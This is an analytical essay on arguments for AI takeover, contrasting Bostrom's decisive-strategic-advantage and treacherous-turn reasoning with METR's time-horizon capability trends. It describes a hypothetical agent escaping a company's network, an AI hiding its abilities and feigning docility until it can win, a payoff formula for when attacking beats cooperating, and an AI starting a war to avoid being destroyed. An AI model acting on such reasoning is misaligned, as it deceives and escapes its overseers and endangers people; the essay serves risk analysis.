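# Smooth capability trends and decisive-advantage thresholds in arguments about AI takeover

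## Two ways of arguing that AI could take over

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain power over humanity that humans can no longer reverse. Nobody has witnessed one, so anyone who expects one has to argue from other evidence. The case for expecting one now rests mainly on two arguments, which start from a contest between minds and from a trend in AI capabilities.

In the contest argument, danger begins when a system can outplan humanity. People dominate the planet because they think and plan better than other animals, and a machine that could outplan all people together could dominate it in turn. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas. On this view, there is a level of skill above which people can no longer outmanoeuvre the machine or switch it off, and further improvement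 in the machine only makes them lose faster.

The chart comes from METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, reported that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. People who argue from this chart extend the line to systems that do a month's or a year's work unaided, and ask who would be in control by then. They don't need a theory of how AI would seize power to make this argument.

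METR said in its announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), that it was unclear how the growth in its trend line corresponds to real-world impact. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complains that other people post the graph as a hint of serious and even existential danger, though he thinks it shows almost nothing about whether such danger will come.

The two arguments are often combined. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, who starts from evidence that, read naively, implies extreme superintelligence within a year, and who expects the resulting systems to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The one-year forecast comes from measurements of progress, but those measurements alone do not establish the claim about a conflict, which is the kind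 of claim Bostrom makes.

### From 2014 to 2026

When Bostrom's book appeared in 2014, nobody was measuring AI agents by the length of their tasks. Between 2018 and 2021 the debate turned to whether progress would be continuous. Paul Christiano argued that slightly weaker systems would already have transformed the economy by the time a decisive one arrived, while Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to jump past that stage. METR published its time-horizon curve in March 2025, and in January 2026 it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) warned that the results were growing more sensitive to analysis choices as models exhausted the available tasks; correcting one modelling mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. On 5 November, after 11 weeks inside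 the AI company Anthropic, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. On 20 November METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published further evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Hamza Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) gives the headline figures from those evaluations second-hand, citing the news site The Information for a frontier time horizon of about one work week that doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

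### Capability, power and outcome

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three things. *Measured capability* is how well a system does on a specified set of tasks. *Strategic power* is an actor's ability to get its way against opponents, given its skill, its resources and theirs. The *outcome* is who ends up in control. A test can establish measured capability without an opponent, but strategic power is undefined until the opponent is specified.

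A hypothetical case shows how the two arguments differ. A company runs an AI agent inside a closed network, and the security team has built barriers so that escaping and taking over the network would take 40 hours of skilled work. For simplicity, suppose the agent completes every task up to its time horizon and fails at every longer one. Its horizon starts at 8 hours and doubles every four months.

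| Month | Time horizon (measured capability) | Horizon divided by length of the escape task (strategic power) | Who controls the network if the agent tries to get out (outcome) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 0.2 | The company |
| 4 | 16 hours | 0.4 | The company |
| 8 | 32 hours | 0.8 | The company |
| 12 | 64 hours | 1.6 | The agent |

The four horizons lie on a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic axis. The trend is the same between the last two points as before, but control of the network changes hands between them, a little after month nine, when the horizon passes 40 hours.

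Changes to the defence can alter the agent's strategic power without changing the curve of its time horizons. If the team adds barriers in month eight that make escape an 80-hour task, the agent's strategic power falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If the team instead doubles the difficulty every four months, strategic power stays at 0.2 and the agent never gets out. And if a careless employee gives the agent an administrator's password, which shortens the escape to 5 hours, the agent can get out in month 0.

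The switch is sharp partly because the toy case assumes all-or-nothing success. A real model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its odds of escape would rise over a period of months. The toy case does not show how steep a similar rise would be in a serious conflict.

The real quantities diverge in much the same way. Measured capability, for example, depends heavily on which tasks are chosen. METR's November figure is about a 40-hour work week at 50% success. In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents succeed on their own at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At roughly even odds of success, then, one measure gives about 40 hours and the other about three. Both figures could be right, because METR's long tasks mostly have answers that a program can check, while much of a laboratory's daily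 work does not. METR found a similar gap within its own update. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A system's strategic power depends on how its abilities compare with everyone else's. Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that a system might use to take control, and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. So a system can get twice as good at something and gain no strategic power if everyone else has meanwhile acquired tools that are twice as good. Strategic power also depends on more than skill. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025),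 of Apollo Research, distinguish a system's capabilities from its *affordances*, meaning the opportunities its surroundings give it to affect the world, and from its *permissions*, meaning what people have authorized it to do. The administrator's password in the example is a permission, so no capability test would have detected it.

The same reading-group summary reports a related objection to Bostrom from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had noted that a comparatively small increase in brain size brought humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis answered that a much larger increase earlier in evolution brought no such gain. If he is right, the power gained from a given increase in intelligence varies widely, so a steady rise in intelligence is weak evidence about how power will grow. Even if one increase in intelligence brought little power, the next could bring much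 more.

Finally, the outcome is separate from strategic power, because an actor may hold power and not use it. If an agent could leave the network in month twelve but has no inclination to, the company stays in charge. Stix and colleagues call the society-wide version of this condition a *state of vulnerability*, in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access and capability to cause a loss of control once a catalyst arrives. The catalyst might be misalignment (a system pursuing aims its makers did not intend) or a malfunction, and life may look entirely normal until it arrives.

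Forecasters similarly switch between different quantities. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. They attribute much of the disagreement about dates to people having different milestones in mind, but add that much disagreement remains even when definitions and information are held constant.

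### Thresholds, trends and warning time

A *threshold* is a value of some quantity at which the outcome changes in kind, not only in degree. In the example, the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours. A ratio of 1 is a better threshold because it stays correct when the security team moves its barriers. A *trend* is a change in some quantity over calendar time that is regular enough to extend. If the time horizon is one work week and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach four work weeks after two doublings, or about seven months, provided the trend continues. How regular a trend looks depends on both what is measured and the scale used. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as the Celsius scale does when each degree adds the same amount of heat.

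A trend and a threshold can belong to the same story, as they do in the table, so the answer to "will it be gradual or sudden?" depends on what "it" refers to. One person can say that the time horizon will change gradually and another that control of the network will change suddenly without contradicting each other.

The older literature was mostly about the outcome. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how investigators might use open sources to detect AI systems outside human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) remark that the founding work on AI safety treated loss of control mainly as a "threshold event", in which people either still control a sufficiently capable system or have lost control of it, with nothing in between. They prefer to treat loss of control as a matter of degree, and they point to work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how people might lose influence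 gradually without any AI system trying to seize power. Loss of control is a wider term than takeover and includes events that people can contain and undo. If it is a matter of degree, the outcome itself may come about gradually. Takeover in the sense used here still has a sharp threshold, however, because people either can still reverse the change or cannot.

Companies also use "threshold" in their policies to mean a point they have chosen on a trend. Anthropic has set one at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems). By then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely. METR's November report put the speed-up at about two, with a plausible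 range from 1.3 to 3. Because that range includes values both below and above two, the estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, although Cotra thinks it has, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A speed-up of exactly two need not bring any change in kind. A threshold chosen this way is useful if it falls well short of the one that matters for takeover, but nobody knows where that is.

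*Warning time* is the time between evidence good enough to act on and the point of no return, the date after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk. Both are hard to date. The point of no return may come before anything visible happens. For example, if the agent escapes in month ten, copies itself to machines elsewhere, and openly seizes the network in month fourteen, the company notices four months too late.

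Evidence that a trend has changed also takes time to arrive, and warning time starts only when people who could respond have good enough grounds to believe it. METR dates the faster progress at Anthropic from about October 2025, but its report came out some thirteen months later. By then Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and a sceptic quoted in Mother Jones complained that the report "is missing too much".

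In the example, a reader of the chart can work out in month 0 that trouble arrives soon after month nine, but only if they also know how hard the escape is, because the 40-hour figure is not on the chart. For the real world, we need to know how much warning each picture implies, taken literally, and whether a smooth metric can register a change in who holds power or would look the same in the month before and the month after. Sarma and colleagues want governments to build monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends, and they name time horizons among the indicators to watch. Such monitoring can work only if the discontinuity shows up in something that somebody is measuring.

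## The classic argument: an AI that outplans humanity

Bostrom never sets out his argument as numbered premises. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for often leaving his conclusion implicit and reconstructs the argument. The second premise of this reconstruction is that if people develop a superintelligence, a system that outperforms humans in virtually every domain, some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom defends this premise mainly in chapters 4 to 6, starting with how fast a machine could improve once it reached roughly human level.

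### The rate of improvement and the crossover

Bostrom writes the rate of improvement as a ratio:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence. $O$ is *optimization power*, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and $R$ is *recalcitrance*, or how hard the system is to improve. The effort comes from the system itself, from the project that builds it and from the rest of the world:

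$$O = O_{\text{system}} + O_{\text{project}} + O_{\text{world}}$$

The *crossover* is the point at which $O_{\text{system}}$ exceeds the other two terms combined. From then on, most of the system's improvement comes from its own work.

Bostrom gives no unit for intelligence, so this equation can't be used to predict dates, but it shows which assumptions lead to an explosion. If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort itself, intelligence grows exponentially, because $dI/dt = I/k$ has the solution $I = Ae^{t/k}$. The doubling time is fixed, so no point on the curve is special.

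To get anything faster, recalcitrance has to fall. In Bostrom's illustration, people put in a constant effort $c$ and the system's capacity still doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce that result only if recalcitrance falls in proportion to $1/I$. Bostrom then adds the system's own effort, which he sets equal to its intelligence:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

The crossover comes when $I = c$. Bostrom calculates that the next doubling then takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and that capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. The equation gives infinite capacity at month 18, but a real system would run into physical limits before then.

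Bostrom leaves out the system's own effort before the crossover, which makes growth seem to change abruptly there. The picture is gentler if the system contributes in proportion to its intelligence all along. Solving the same equation on both sides of the crossover gives these doubling times:

| Capacity, as a multiple of its value at the crossover | Months the doubling takes |
|---|---|
| ⅛ to ¼ | 15.3 |
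| ¼ to ½ | 13.3 |
| ½ to 1 | 10.5 |
| 1 to 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 4.7 |
| 4 to 8 | 2.7 |
| 8 to 16 | 1.5 |

The crossover changes who does most of the work, but the system's capacity doesn't jump there. The doublings get shorter both before and after it, so a chart of capacity would show a smooth, steepening curve.

Passing the crossover doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, a system far beyond the crossover would improve by the same amount every month.

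Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low around human level partly because of what he calls *overhangs*, which are resources that exist before any system can use them. By the time somebody writes human-level software, there may already be enough computers to run vast numbers of copies. Existing text is another overhang. Bostrom imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's session on this chapter, found the case for a fast takeoff weak, because both overhangs seemed likely to be used up already and could happen only once. The argument about reading has held up least well, because developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start, so the models would not reach human level with a library still unread.

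One of Bostrom's examples does produce a sudden change in measured performance. He imagines an AI with two parts, one that applies specialized techniques and one that reasons about anything. The system uses whichever part gives better answers, so improving the general reasoner doesn't raise the overall score until it overtakes the specialized part. After that, the score rises as fast as the general reasoner improves. The general reasoner improves steadily throughout, so anyone who tested it separately would expect the change.

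### Six superpowers

Bostrom lists six tasks that matter for gaining power, and says that a system has the corresponding superpower if it excels at the task by a wide enough margin. He uses these tasks instead of specifying how intelligent a system would have to be to become dangerous. If we somehow established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, he writes, we would have no idea what it could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose programs that solve IQ-test questions and not much else.

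| Superpower | Skills | Use in gaining power |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | AI programming, research on improving cognition | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Planning, forecasting, setting priorities, analysis of how best to reach a distant goal | Achieving distant goals, overcoming intelligent opposition |
| Social manipulation | Modelling people's psychology, persuasion | Recruiting supporters, persuading its keepers to release it, swaying states |
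| Hacking | Finding and exploiting security flaws | Taking computers, money and infrastructure; escaping confinement |
| Technology research | Designing advanced technologies and ways to develop them | Creating military force and surveillance |
| Economic productivity | Skilled intellectual work that people will pay for | Buying influence, services and hardware |

The outplanning argument takes its name from strategizing, which differs from ordinary skill at long tasks because its definition includes intelligent opposition. In the earlier example of an agent inside a company's network, the barriers amounted to a fixed 40 hours of work. Suppose the security team also watches the network and reacts to what it sees. The agent now has to forecast which of its moves the team will notice and how the team will respond, and it has to decide which of several unfinished plans to abandon when one goes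 wrong. An agent could be excellent at month-long programming jobs without having done any of this, because a program doesn't change its behaviour to defeat the programmer.

A takeover might not need superhuman strategy. Bostrom retells a scenario by Yudkowsky in which an AI takes over by inventing a technology far beyond anything people have. He remarks that the strategy is only human-level, since a human thought of it.

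Bostrom also argues that a system with one superpower could often acquire the others. The clearest case is intelligence amplification, because a system that can make itself more intelligent can develop whatever skills it lacks. A system that is brilliant at strategy could do this indirectly, by leading human programmers to choose to work on making it more intelligent. A participant in the reading group's discussion of *Superintelligence 8* adds that a system could recruit AI researchers through superhuman persuasion, or through ordinary persuasion backed by a lot of money, which it might get by hacking or honest work.

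All these routes take time, and people could block most of them. Bostrom makes the strong form of the claim only for a system with no competing agents. Such a system could safely work its way to any capability it wanted, so its starting level would hardly matter as long as it exceeded some minimum. He calls one such minimum the *wise-singleton sustainability threshold*, which is the set of capabilities a patient, careful and unopposed actor would need to eventually colonize much of the reachable universe. The summary in *Superintelligence 8* notes that this threshold appears to be low and that human intelligence already exceeds it. Humanity hasn't colonized space, in part because it is neither patient nor a single actor. Bostrom writes that if a system does have opponents, its ability relative to theirs is what matters.

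He is also unsure whether an AI could have one superpower without the others. An AI that was superhuman at engineering but poor at everything else might not understand what its users wanted or be able to get the materials for its designs, so it might not have the technology superpower. If that is right, dangerous abilities are likely to arrive together.

### The takeover scenario and the treacherous turn

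Bostrom combines these pieces into a four-phase story. In the *pre-criticality* phase, researchers build a *seed AI*, which can improve itself but still relies on them for most of the work. The *recursive self-improvement* phase begins when the AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are, and by the end of it the AI has all six superpowers. In the *covert preparation* phase, the AI makes a long-term plan, hides its abilities, and pretends to be docile while it escapes any confinement and gathers money, computers and human helpers. In the *overt implementation* phase, it is strong enough to act openly. It may attack people directly, or ignore them and cover the planet with its own construction projects, which would be just as fatal.

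Bostrom warns readers not to fixate on the details of any such scenario. A superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could, so a concrete scenario only puts a lower limit on how quickly it could achieve its goals.

The story assumes that the AI will seek power. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, traces this assumption to Bostrom's claims that a system's intelligence doesn't determine its final goals and that almost any final goal gives a system reason to acquire resources. Someone who rejects either claim can accept the story's claims about superpowers and still not expect a takeover.

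Bostrom calls the switch from covert to overt action the *treacherous turn*. An AI with hostile aims behaves well while it is weak, because good behaviour is its best strategy, and turns on people only when it is strong enough to win. A friendly AI would behave well at both stages, so the two would look alike for as long as people could still correct them. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be poor evidence that an AI was friendly.

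A simple calculation shows why the turn can be sudden even when the AI's strength is growing slowly. Let $p$ be the chance that a takeover attempt succeeds, $W$ the value of success to the AI, $L$ the value of failure, and $C$ the value of continuing to cooperate. The AI does better by attacking when

$$p > \frac{C - L}{W - L}.$$

If an AI values success at 100, failure at 0 and cooperation at 20, it attacks when its chance of success exceeds 20%. If that chance rises by one percentage point a month, the AI cooperates fully at 19% and attacks two months later, at 21%. A patient AI would also consider that it could expect better odds by waiting, which raises the value of cooperating, $C$, and delays the attack. An AI that expected its makers to retrain or replace it soon would have less to gain from waiting.

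Bostrom argues that an AI might accept worse odds than people would. Someone with enough to live on will rarely stake everything on an even chance of doubling it, because the second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI could have goals for which the second is worth just as much.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduces the idea of a decisive strategic advantage while discussing rival projects. A project has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He finds that in six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile, the nearest rival trailed the leader by 1 to 60 months. Whether a lead of that length would be decisive depends on how fast the technology is advancing.

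A lead can also widen. In Bostrom's example, an AI project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and its closest rival is six months behind. The two projects overlap for six months, but the leader reaches strong superintelligence in month 12, three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and can use that time to shut the rival down.

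Most of the gap in that example opens late. KatjaGrace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7*, another of the reading group's sessions, that before the crossover most of a system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. On that view, the leader can't pull far ahead until it is doing most of its own research.

So far the contest is between groups of people who each have an AI. Bostrom then argues that a superintelligence might also assert itself against both the project that built it and everyone else. The same definition applies, but the AI's opponent is now humanity. One company's lead over another is a poor measure of an AI's lead over humanity, because both companies may be losing control of their systems at the same rate.

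It can be hard to tell whether an advantage was decisive, even long afterwards. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion doubts this, because the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The answer depends on how the Soviet Union would have responded, so counting American bombs won't settle it.

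The United States did not try to rule the world, and Bostrom treats having an advantage and using it as separate questions. The definition in Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* combines them. An actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and must plausibly have the political will to do so. This makes sense for governments, which would never use some of their options. It suits AI less well, because people may not find out what a system is willing to do until it is too late to take the advantage away.

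Pimpale also notes that nuclear states can retaliate after a devastating first strike, so a decisive advantage over them requires some way to destroy their weapons, stop their leaders from ordering retaliation, or survive the response. Critics he cites add that designing a superior weapon takes physical experiments as well as intelligence, and that armed forces need time to make a new weapon work in the field.

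### Which premises need a sharp threshold

A decisive advantage is a threshold by definition, since an actor either can take control or can't, but the threshold isn't necessarily sharp. It is sharp if a small gain in capability raises the chance of a successful takeover from very low to very high. Most of Bostrom's premises don't require a sharp threshold.

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
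| Past the crossover, improvement speeds up | Neither a sharp threshold nor a large gap; recalcitrance must not rise too quickly |
| A system with one superpower can acquire the rest | A large gap between the system and anyone who might stop it |
| A system gains a decisive strategic advantage | A large gap between the system and all its opponents together |
| A hostile system cooperates until it expects to win | A sharp switch in behaviour, which a gradual rise in strength can trigger |
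| People see no failed attempts from which they could learn | A sharp threshold, or hostile systems that all wait |

The most pessimistic versions of the argument depend heavily on the last premise. Suppose that the chance of a successful takeover rises slowly and that many AI systems are in use. Some of them are likely to be impatient or to overestimate their strength, and to try when their chance is 5%. Nearly all of those attempts will fail, and people will learn from them. Such failures can be avoided only if the chance jumps from negligible to high, or if every hostile system has the patience and judgement to wait. The treacherous turn can therefore make a sharp threshold unnecessary, but only if even the weaker systems that come first show that restraint.

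Formal models of the argument tend to hide these differences. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw it as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures cause an accident. Catastrophe requires six conditions to hold at once, including that somebody builds a seed AI, containment fails, and nothing deters the resulting system. Each condition is either true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought the quantities too uncertain to estimate. The diagram therefore can't show containment weakening gradually before it fails.

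Their model does show that humans can close the gap. They list ways to keep an AI from gaining a decisive advantage, including enhancing people so they can keep up with it and using other AI systems to hold it in check.

### Later versions

Writers after Bostrom have mostly weakened his premises by dropping the requirement of world domination, a single all-powerful system, or a sudden jump in capability.

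Kaj Sotala proposed a lower threshold, the *major strategic advantage*, which is a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where catastrophic means serious damage worldwide and at least 10 million deaths. He pointed out that an AI might destroy most of civilization and itself in the process, which would be a catastrophe even though the AI never dominated anything and so never had a decisive strategic advantage. A system would reach Sotala's threshold before it could take over, perhaps well before. He also describes an AI that expects people to destroy it and starts a nuclear war it knows it will lose, because the chaos gives it some chance of surviving. In the calculation above, $C$ is close to zero for such a system, so it attacks even at very poor odds.

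A major strategic advantage is not enough for takeover in the sense used here, since people may recover from a catastrophe. The concept matters for the threshold argument because it distinguishes the date when an AI could do terrible damage from the date when it could take over. Bostrom's scenario treats the two as the same.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, presents a version of the argument that does not depend on a single system, which he calls the second species argument. Its premises are that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that those AIs will be agents pursuing large-scale goals of their own, and that these goals will conflict with human ones. The conclusion is that the AIs will end up in control of the future, much as humans ended up in control of the gorillas' future. This could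 happen through one AI that makes technological breakthroughs nobody else can match, or through many AIs that gain influence gradually as people hand them more of the economy. The argument requires a large gap in intelligence, but that gap could take years to develop.

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that a gradual takeoff could still give one project a decisive advantage. An industrial country sent back 30 years with all its technology would have had a good chance of dominating its neighbours. No real country gets a 30-year lead, but a three-year lead is realistic, and if AI made technology advance ten times as fast, three years would contain 30 years' worth of progress. If technology advanced a hundred times as fast, a lead of about four months would be enough.

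In the discussion that followed, Christiano and others doubted that a project could keep such a lead. A company that keeps its inventions to itself earns less than competitors that sell theirs, and in a fast-growing economy it would soon be unable to afford the computers it needed. Kokotajlo partly agreed and shifted towards seeing governments as the likelier winners, because they can tax everyone else's growth to pay for a secret project. One participant thought that a rival who stole the leader's code might still fall behind, because three years or less might not be long enough to learn to use it as skilfully as the leader. Another replied that learning how stolen code works would probably speed up along with innovation. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the first participant being right, because if copying speeds up as much as invention, a three-year lead shrinks to about four months, which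 contain only as much progress as three years did before.

A more recent proposal returns to outplanning and tries to define exactly which ability would be dangerous. The concern is *strategically superhuman agents*, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The human benchmark is the skill of leading chief executives, military officers and statesmen. Strategic power also depends on resources, so an AI sealed inside a perfect simulation has none, whatever its talents, and a clever agent on a laptop qualifies only if it has enough resources to compete with the strongest human groups. On this view, AI poses no existential risk until agents are at least strategically human-level. Under the proposal, an AI could in principle improve itself very quickly and still never reach that level, because it would have to learn about people mainly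 from records rather than by dealing with them.

A commenter objected that this bar rises over time. As people use AI to plan and negotiate, the best human groups get better, so an agent has to be more capable to beat them and might never do so, however powerful AI becomes. The proposal's author agreed that people could in principle keep raising the bar faster than AI improves, but didn't count on it, because an AI agent could use the same tools, except for improvements to people themselves, such as brain implants.

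The objection and the answer are both sound within limits. Together they imply that the threshold rises over time instead of staying fixed, as in the earlier example where the security team makes escape twice as hard every four months. Whether an AI crosses the threshold then depends on how fast its capabilities grow relative to it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the best-known recent version in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The full claim, as quoted in *Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Their central argument is that engineers can test their methods only before an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, but the methods have to work after it is, and nobody can be sure that what worked on the weaker system will work on the stronger one. Adler, in his review,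 also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with landing a spacecraft, where engineers who fail lose some years and a few hundred million dollars, then try again.

Even if the AI took years to go from harmless to unstoppable, there would still be a first moment at which it could win, so the division between before and after doesn't require a sudden change in capability. A slow change does weaken the claim that nothing learned before that moment will carry over, because engineers could test their methods on systems very close to the dangerous ones. Some of the worry remains, because a hostile system would have a reason to behave differently once it could win, and in the treacherous-turn scenario no earlier test would reveal that.

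Joe Carlsmith's 2024 essay on *first critical tries* asks whether such a moment has to come. He ties it to the first time AIs could disempower humanity if they tried, which could happen in several ways. A single AI might be able to take over alone, a group might be able to do it by coordinating, or people might lose control because many AIs sought power in the same period without coordinating. Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly avoid ever giving a single AI the power to take over alone, and should try to. He finds it much harder to see how they could use superhuman agents throughout the economy and still avoid the cases that involve many AIs. So whether there is one critical moment depends partly on how people distribute power among their AI systems, which a capability test can't measure.

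### If no single step is decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question the idea that reaching some level of AI capability brings victory. They define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. If capability levels are numbered CL-1, CL-2 and so on, people who want their country to win the race to AGI seem to imagine a level CL-N at which AI gives a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, including anyone at CL-(N−1). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see no reason to assume that such a level exists. Perhaps a country at CL-30 could dominate one at CL-15, but no country could dominate another that was only one level behind.

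They also doubt that anyone will get 15 steps ahead. Progress at the frontier may become more expensive while imitation stays cheap, since a follower can train its own model on a leader's outputs. Well-funded states can steal models, because the AI companies' security is far too weak to stop them. And a state that sees a rival about to gain a decisive advantage can sabotage or bomb its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a large lead could still open up if an AI finds more efficient ways to train AI. It might then produce a successor that finds still better ones, and so on, provided that each round doesn't yield less than the last.

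The best reply on behalf of the classic argument is to accept all of this about steps. Bostrom's premise requires a large gap, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a large gap could be decisive. If CL-30 beats CL-15 but no single step between them was decisive, then fifteen indecisive steps added up to a decisive lead. Their argument implies that there is no particular day on which a country wins, which is a problem for anyone who plans to race towards that day, but it does not show that gradual progress is safe.

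The reply is stronger when the opponent is humanity and not a rival state. A rival state keeps advancing and can steal whatever it fails to invent. People without AI stay at roughly the same level of capability, so every advance in AI widens the gap. People with AI are in a better position, but only if the systems they rely on are on their side. If the leading systems are hostile, a government that steals one has acquired another hostile system, so theft can help it catch up with a rival state but not with hostile AI. The relevant gap is therefore between the most capable hostile system and the most capable system people can trust. If trustworthy systems are only one step behind, the doubts about single steps apply to AI takeover too.

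Sabotage and bombing could also be used against an AI, since a data centre is still physically vulnerable when an AI controls it. But states would need to see the AI as a threat first, and in the covert phase of Bostrom's scenario it avoids giving them a reason to.

None of this settles how large a gap would be decisive, and estimates vary wildly. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that if an AI were to humans as humans are to ants, whoever had it would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. Smaller gaps have been enough in the past. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how the Normans, with a modest edge in cavalry, castles and organization, came to dominate richer and more populous societies. Participants in KatjaGrace's discussion bring up the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas, in which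 a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Others there reply that disease and large numbers of local allies explain much of the Spanish success. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could also find allies, and that a takeover might look like a war between human factions with the AI advising one of them.

Brain size doesn't predict which species will dominate either. Davis asks what would follow if a superintelligence were to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule them.

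In the same discussion, Christiano offered a rough calculation. If AI made a project with a billion-dollar budget a thousand times as productive, the project would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At ten thousand times, it would account for a modest fraction of world output, and he thought governments would be more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than to submit to it. Another participant objected that a project could win without outproducing the world, because it could steal or concentrate on a small part of the economy, such as the armed forces. Christiano agreed that a very fast change could confer a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

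## The time-horizon curve and how it entered arguments about risk

To judge whether AI is changing fast enough to surprise most of the world, people need a measurement that covers many years, and until 2025 they lacked a good one. Researchers scored models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and each benchmark stopped being informative once models got nearly everything right. Scores on its harder replacement weren't comparable with the old ones, so nobody could join them into a single trend line. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* credits METR with getting around this problem by measuring every task's difficulty in the same unit, the time it takes a skilled person.

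### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, describes the procedure. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person anywhere from about a second to about 30 hours. In one three-second task, the model has to say which of four files is a shell script, and the answer is obvious from the file names. In a nine-minute task, it has to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every attempt.

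METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a length of four hours, while an ordinary average would give five. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

Each model then makes about eight attempts at each task, working through software that lets it run commands and use tools. Some tasks yield a score instead of a pass or a fail, and for these the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance. Finally, they fit a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

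$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the task's length, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If the logarithms are base 2, $\beta$ is the change in the log-odds of success each time the task length doubles.

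Take a model with a horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The curve gives these chances of success:

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 92% |
| 40 minutes | 86% |
| 80 minutes | 77% |
| 160 minutes | 65% |
| 320 minutes | 50% |
| 640 minutes (10 hours 40 minutes) | 35% |
| 1,280 minutes (21 hours 20 minutes) | 23% |

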